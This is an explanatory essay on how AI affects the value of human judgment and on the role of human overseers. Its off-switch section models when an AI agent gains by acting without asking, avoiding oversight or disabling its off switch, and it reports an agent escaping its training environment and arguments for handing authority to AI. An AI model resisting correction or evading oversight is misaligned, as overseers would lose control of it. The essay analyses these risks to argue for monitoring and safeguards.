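Employers were paying more for decision-making long before language models. In *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job* (2021), the economist David Deming finds that Americans' earnings growth over a career more than doubled between 1960 and 2017, and that the age at which earnings peak rose from the late thirties to the mid-fifties. Much of the change came from workers moving into occupations where people make many decisions and keep improving with experience.

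This seems to support the 2016 argument, since computers were making routine work cheaper throughout the period. But in Deming's model, experience is valuable because it helps workers predict more accurately what will happen if they take a particular action. Agrawal and colleagues would call this prediction, which AI makes cheaper. So the skills that earned more until 2017 could earn less from now on.

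More recent data show a gap between junior and senior workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, similarly found that firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff than other firms did, but did not cut senior staff.

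Other evidence is weaker. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours in Danish records up to 2024. In 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no rise in unemployment among American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for those jobs. In a survey that Goldsmith-Pinkham cites, about 40% of Americans used generative AI for work, but for only about 5% of all working hours, so small effects on pay across the whole economy aren't surprising.

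*AI Is Simultaneously Aiding and Replacing Workers, Wage Data Suggest* (J. Scott Davis, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2026) compares wage growth across occupations. Greater exposure to AI went with faster wage growth in occupations where experienced workers already earned much more than beginners, and with slower growth where they earned only a little more. This pattern would fit AI raising the value of experienced workers' judgment, but several other explanations fit too.

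Senior staff bring more than judgment. Clients trust them, they know whom to call when something breaks, and they take the blame when a project fails. Any of these could become more valuable even if their judgment did not. Their pay could also rise because there are fewer of them, perhaps because firms stopped training beginners years ago. And average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. If a firm employs one senior person at $100,000 and another at $140,000, and lets the lower-paid one go, its average senior salary rises from $120,000 to $140,000.

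Conversely, good judgment can become more valuable without earning more. People may accept low pay for work they like. In the games experiment, 92% of the designers were willing to pay something to design a game rather than skip the task, although this partly reflects the bonus they expected to earn. If many people want to make the interesting decisions and few employers need them to, competition will keep pay low.

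### Who gains from AI assistance

Wages reflect all these influences, so it is better to compare people with good and ordinary judgment, with and without AI. Suppose a project earns the following profits, in thousands of dollars, depending on who manages it.

| Situation | Ordinary manager | Manager with good judgment | Worth of good judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| With an AI that complements judgment | 130 | 150 | 20 |
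| With an AI that replaces some judgment | 130 | 134 | 4 |

The better manager produces more with either AI than without it, so an employer who can't find enough managers of any kind may pay both managers more. Yet the second AI has cut the value of good judgment by more than half. Wages for senior staff could rise with either AI, so a rise can't show that judgment and prediction are complements.

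A study that many writers cited as evidence of rising returns to judgment should carry no weight, because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the research. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, had reported in late 2024 that an AI tool for discovering materials nearly doubled the output of the best scientists at a large company and did little for the weakest third. The best scientists were supposedly better at judging which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

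Two sounder experiments suggest different answers. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024), Caplin, Deming and colleagues gave people AI help with a task that had correct answers. The least able people improved most, so the AI narrowed the gap between good and poor performers. But among people of equal ability, those who knew how good they were gained more, because they could tell when to rely on the AI. The researchers estimate that if everyone had known their own ability, the AI would have narrowed the gap nearly twice as much. Knowing when to rely on the AI is a different skill from knowing what an outcome is worth, and it is less valuable if the AI is nearly always right.

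In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose problems had no correct answers to look up. They randomly assigned the owners either a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The adviser made no difference on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with it, and those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8% worse. The struggling owners asked for help with harder problems, which may explain part of the gap.

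This is what we would expect if AI complements the ability to choose what to work on and which advice to follow. It also fits Agrawal and colleagues' prediction that better tools may eventually widen the gap between workers. But past success is a rough measure of judgment, because an owner with savings and a good location can act on advice that would ruin an owner without them. GPT-4 also gave weak advice by today's standards, and a better model might have steered the struggling owners away from their worst ideas. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a current model, after testing how well each owner can tell good advice from bad. If the owners who do best on that test still gain the most, human judgment complements AI in this kind of work. If the gap closes, the better model has probably made up for the judgment that the other owners lacked.

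## The long-run role of human overseers

A human overseer has the right to check, correct or stop a machine's decisions, but can't watch all of them. If machines come to estimate people's values well, overseers will find fewer mistakes to correct and may introduce some themselves, as many of the New York judges did.

### Limited attention

In their 2018 paper on hidden costs and opportunities, Agrawal and colleagues consider a person with formal authority over many kinds of decision, all of which have AI predictions. The person may also spot a hidden cost or opportunity in the kinds of decision they watch. In the others, the prediction alone determines the decision, so the machine has real authority. The more kinds of decision the person watches, the worse they get at spotting the hidden costs in each.

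Suppose a company gets a perfect forecast of demand in each of ten countries, and a manager looks for legal problems that the forecasts don't cover. Spotting every such problem would be worth $100,000 a year in the riskiest country, $90,000 in the next, and so on down to $10,000. A manager who watches one country spots 92% of its problems, and that share falls by eight percentage points with each country added.

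| Countries watched, riskiest first | Share of problems spotted | Yearly value of watching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | $92,000 |
| 3 | 76% | $205,200 |
| 5 | 60% | $240,000 |
| 6 | 52% | $234,000 |
| 10 | 20% | $110,000 |

The manager should watch five countries. Adding the sixth would gain $26,000 there but lose $32,000 in the other five. The machine therefore decides alone in the sixth country, even though the manager would have improved the result there. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the best arrangement always has such a cut-off. If the company runs into a legal problem in the sixth country, the manager will look negligent, even though they used their attention as well as they could.

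Better prediction can move the cut-off so that people watch less. Suppose the company has forecasts only half the time, and that spotting a local partner when it has no forecast is worth $20,000 more per country than spotting a legal problem when it has a forecast. If the manager spots half of these partners regardless of how many countries they watch, they should watch seven. Once the company always has a forecast, only legal problems matter, and the best number of countries to watch falls to five.

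This result depends on the assumption that spreading attention makes people worse at spotting costs but not at spotting opportunities. If it hurt both equally, the best number in this example would be five either way. Agrawal and colleagues also prove the result only for cases where, at the cut-off, spotting costs with a forecast is worth no more than spotting opportunities without one.

More complex work also shifts decisions to the machine. If decisions in the two riskiest countries came up twice as often, the manager should watch four countries instead of five, to protect their judgment where they use it most. Agrawal and colleagues can't say whether people would then use more or less judgment overall, because people would use it more often but on fewer kinds of decision.

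The model doesn't include a machine that learns values. If such a machine caught 90% of the legal problems in every country, and the manager spotted the rest at the same rates as before, it would still be best for the manager to watch five countries. But this work would be worth $24,000 a year instead of $240,000, and $24,000 probably wouldn't cover the manager's pay.

### The off-switch game

Even an attentive overseer is useful only if the machine accepts correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would have a reason to accept it. The machine's objective is to do what is good for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take an action worth U to the human without asking, where U may be negative. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine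 off.

If the machine expects the action to be good on average, its alternative to waiting is to go ahead. Waiting for a human who never makes mistakes then gains

P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0],

which is the chance that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm if it is. When the machine's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals

σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ),

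where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose an AI purchasing agent wants to replace a supplier and expects the change to be worth 1 to the company. The table shows what the agent gains by asking a manager first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model people as making mistakes mostly when little is at stake, but for simplicity the manager here makes the wrong choice at a fixed rate.

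| Standard deviation of the agent's belief | Chance the change is harmful | Gain from asking an error-free manager | Gain if the manager errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which asking doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 0.216 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | −0.033 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.097 | 0.4% |

Asking an error-free manager never makes the result worse, but the gain almost disappears once the agent is fairly sure of what the company wants. If the delay from asking lowers the payoff by 0.01, an agent whose uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.5 should go ahead without asking. If the manager makes mistakes, the agent has a reason to avoid oversight even when asking causes no delay. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) highlights the same combination of a very certain machine and an irrational human.

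A machine should sometimes ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Similarly, if a preference model really did know what people want better than they can express it, it should sometimes ignore their instructions.

The danger is that a machine may be confident but wrong about what people want. Suppose the purchasing agent's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, but it should be 2 given how often the agent misjudges the company's wishes. The agent calculates that asking the manager who errs 10% of the time would lose about 0.10, so it replaces the supplier without asking. In fact, asking would have gained 0.22 on average. The agent can't discover this from its own estimate, because that estimate understates its uncertainty.

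Developers can't solve this by making machines extremely unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes a machine less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In their game, the human's decision is also the machine's only source of information about U. A machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn about U from those sources, and then decide for itself. Records of people's past choices are one such source, so better preference models could weaken the incentive to defer in this way too.

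A human overseer can still be useful when an agent understands human values well. The human may know a fact about the world that the agent lacks, as a footnote to the paper explains. A manager who has heard that the new supplier is about to go bankrupt should stop the change, even if the agent understands the company's priorities perfectly.

### Accepting correction as a rule

Developers can also train a machine to accept correction whether or not it calculates that doing so is worthwhile. OpenAI takes this approach in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, revised in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

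*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on how a model should combine its predictions with a user's own decisions. The model may consider what the user would want after reflection, and can point out that they might regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The same applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people who are about to do something foolish but letting them do it. A new section of the spec also requires models to support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and to report any sign that oversight has been compromised.

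In the purchasing agent example, always asking the manager who errs 10% of the time loses 0.097 if the agent's confidence is justified and gains 0.216 if its standard deviation should be 2. The rule is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 31% chance that the agent is this overconfident. With a manager who errs only 1% of the time, a 1.5% chance is enough. A deference rule is much easier to justify when the overseers are good, and also when a mistaken action would do irreversible damage, which this example leaves out.

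Writing the rule down doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Barriers outside the model, such as limits on which computers it can reach, don't depend on what the model believes about human values, but they can also fail. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped its closed training environment, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Using both written rules and outside barriers seems sensible, since a model that evades one may still be constrained by the other.

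### What the law expects of overseers

Many laws rely on a person who can override an algorithm to catch its mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies also do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the official who approved the result.

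Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. Much of his evidence concerns prediction errors, so it doesn't show that officials are equally bad at noticing when an algorithm applies the wrong values. An agency could test this too by slipping 100 decisions with known flaws into the officials' normal work and counting how many they catch, much as airports test security staff by adding images of weapons to luggage scans.

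Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more careful than many of the policies Green criticised. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could formally comply even if its overseers approve almost everything.

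The Act originally set these requirements to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### From every case to a sample

Utah is trying a different arrangement, in which human review shrinks as evidence accumulates. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample.

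The number of patients limits what the physician can learn. Suppose the AI makes a harmful choice for one patient in 100, and the physician recognises every such choice. The chance of seeing none is 37% in the first 100 patients and below 1% in the first 500. If the rate is one in 1,000, the first 500 patients will probably include none.

Checking a weekly sample of an AI's decisions will probably reveal a common error within weeks, but people may be harmed before then. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 50 of them, and a software update raises the rate of harmful choices to 2%. The physician has a 64% chance of seeing at least one harmful prescription in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks. By the end of the second week, about 40 patients will have received one. That may be tolerable for acne creams, which patients can stop using, but not for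 a drug that can cause permanent damage in days.

Sampling eases the attention problem, because the physician can check 50 prescriptions a week with equal care whether the AI writes 1,000 or 100,000. A random sample also lets the physician estimate how often the AI goes wrong overall, which isn't possible from the riskiest cases alone. A hospital could use both methods, since each catches errors the other misses.

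The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months, relaxes only specified rules and states that it isn't an endorsement. It also largely preserves patients' right to sue if the AI's use physically harms them. Officials made some of the most important judgments before the first patient arrived, when they agreed what the AI may treat and how soon a physician may stop checking every case.

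### Whether overseers keep their skill

An overseer who rarely decides anything may lose the ability to tell when the machine is wrong. The colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites, by Budzyń and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence so far. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four clinics in Poland that began using AI to help find precancerous growths. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

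The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. It also tested only spotting growths, which is prediction, so it doesn't show whether doctors who follow an AI's treatment advice become worse at weighing a patient's priorities. But an overseer usually needs to notice an error before weighing its importance, so losing skill at prediction weakens oversight of both prediction and the weighing of priorities.

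New overseers also need a way to learn the work. Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, argue that junior staff used to develop judgment while doing routine analysis, because they got feedback from experienced colleagues and saw how decisions turned out. If AI does the analysis, the organisation still gets the output, but junior staff miss that training. Their example is a student whose AI-written vaccination plan looks thorough but ignores unreliable refrigeration, power cuts and low public trust, so it would almost certainly fail.

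The concern that AI may keep junior workers from learning to become overseers rests on experience in business, universities and diplomacy rather than on data. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, which fits the concern but doesn't show that those who remain learn less. Simple arithmetic makes the concern plausible. Suppose a profession needs 1,000 senior overseers who each serve for 25 years, and one junior in ten becomes good enough. To replace the 40 overseers who leave each year, it must take on 400 juniors a year. If firms hire only 100 because AI does the rest of their work, the profession will eventually have 250 overseers.

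No single firm has much reason to prevent juniors from losing practice, because it would pay for their training and a competitor might then hire them. AI could cheaply produce simulated cases to replace some of that practice. These will work best where somebody knows the right answer. Trade-offs between patients' aims often have no right answer, so juniors may still need to talk to patients and find out later how they feel about the result.

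### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to argue publicly about whether people should remain overseers at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Mills, they reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers once the cars are clearly safer.

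Mills also listed remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that there would also be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people decided less well. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

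Executives at other companies rejected the idea of a handover to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO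 pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

The two sides' stated positions are closer than they sound. Both want to sell AI that does more work by itself, and both say that people should keep control of society. Amodei's distinction also fits the legitimacy argument, which is about machines imposing trade-offs on people who never agreed to them, not about machines driving cars. But an AI that completes enough tasks can end up governing people. If an AI handles every disability benefit claim from beginning to end, the weight it gives to wrongly refusing a claim, relative to wrongly approving one, determines how many people with a genuine disability go without help.

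Others in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”*, describes a Harvard lecture in which he said that people agree on it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball urged the audience to reject it. In the published version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he states that the views are his own. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company said rule by AI was not his "preferred outcome", but that he couldn't see where else superintelligence would lead. These are impressions of what insiders believe, and insiders could be wrong about what is inevitable.

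In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on November 30 to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin explains, AI companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where to set that limit, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

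One proposal is to track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity reflects general capability, but it is weak evidence of whether overseers can keep up. Two models could predict text equally well while one explains its plans clearly and the other hides them. To test monitoring directly, researchers could plant harmful actions in a model's work and count how many the overseers find.

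### Four possible roles

People could oversee machines in at least four ways, and they don't all require the same skills.

| Role | What the person does | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reviewer | Approves or changes each decision | Important decisions where the person knows something the machine doesn't | Attention runs out and approval becomes routine |
| Auditor of samples | Checks some decisions to find out how often the machine errs | Frequent decisions that people can reverse | Rare errors escape notice |
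| Setter of objectives | Chooses the trade-offs and the limits on what the machine may do | Conflicts between people's interests | New situations arise that nobody considered |
| Holder of a veto | Stops a plan or shuts down the system | Rare decisions that could do severe harm | The person may not recognise the danger in time |

Human review of individual cases is likely to shrink the most. As machines make fewer mistakes, reviewers will catch fewer for the same effort, and a reviewer who errs as often as before will eventually do more harm than good. Case review will last longest where people have relevant information that machines lack, such as what a patient will tell only a doctor they trust.

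An auditor has a better chance of remaining useful, because they don't always have to judge better than the machine. A hospital could ask a random sample of patients, six months after treatment, whether they were glad of the treatment an AI recommended. If satisfaction falls among the frailest patients, the auditor has found a problem without knowing what the AI should have recommended to any of them. Patients' answers can mislead, but they give the hospital a check that doesn't come from the AI's own estimates.

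If the legitimacy argument is right, people don't need to outperform machines to set objectives. But a council that decides how much damage to farmland is acceptable needs to understand what it is choosing. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If that happened, the councillors would still vote, but only on options and consequences that machines had described to them.

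Someone with a veto has to recognise when a plan is dangerous enough to stop, which is often easier than knowing which plan is best. The decision threshold from the fraud example applies here too. Suppose allowing a disastrous plan is 1,000 times as bad as stopping a good one. The person with the veto should then stop any plan with more than about a 0.1% chance of disaster, so most of the plans they stop may turn out to have been harmless. But if only one plan in 10,000 is disastrous, they should let a plan go ahead unless a warning sign makes disaster at least ten times as likely as usual.

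A human veto is worth little without monitoring that warns the overseer when to use it, and those warnings shouldn't come only from the machine that made the plan. The overseer also needs an off switch that works without the machine's cooperation, because overconfidence makes a machine both more likely to need a veto and less likely to accept one.

Auditors and veto holders usually learn what a bad decision looks like by handling ordinary cases. A hospital that gives up case review as soon as its AI outperforms the doctors may save money for years, then struggle to find anyone who can audit the AI. It could instead have doctors decide a small share of cases before seeing the AI's advice. This would preserve some skill and show whether the doctors still catch anything the AI misses, but some patients would get worse care if the hospital followed the doctors' answers. The hospital can avoid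 most of that harm by having the doctors record their decisions and compare them with the AI's before treatment.
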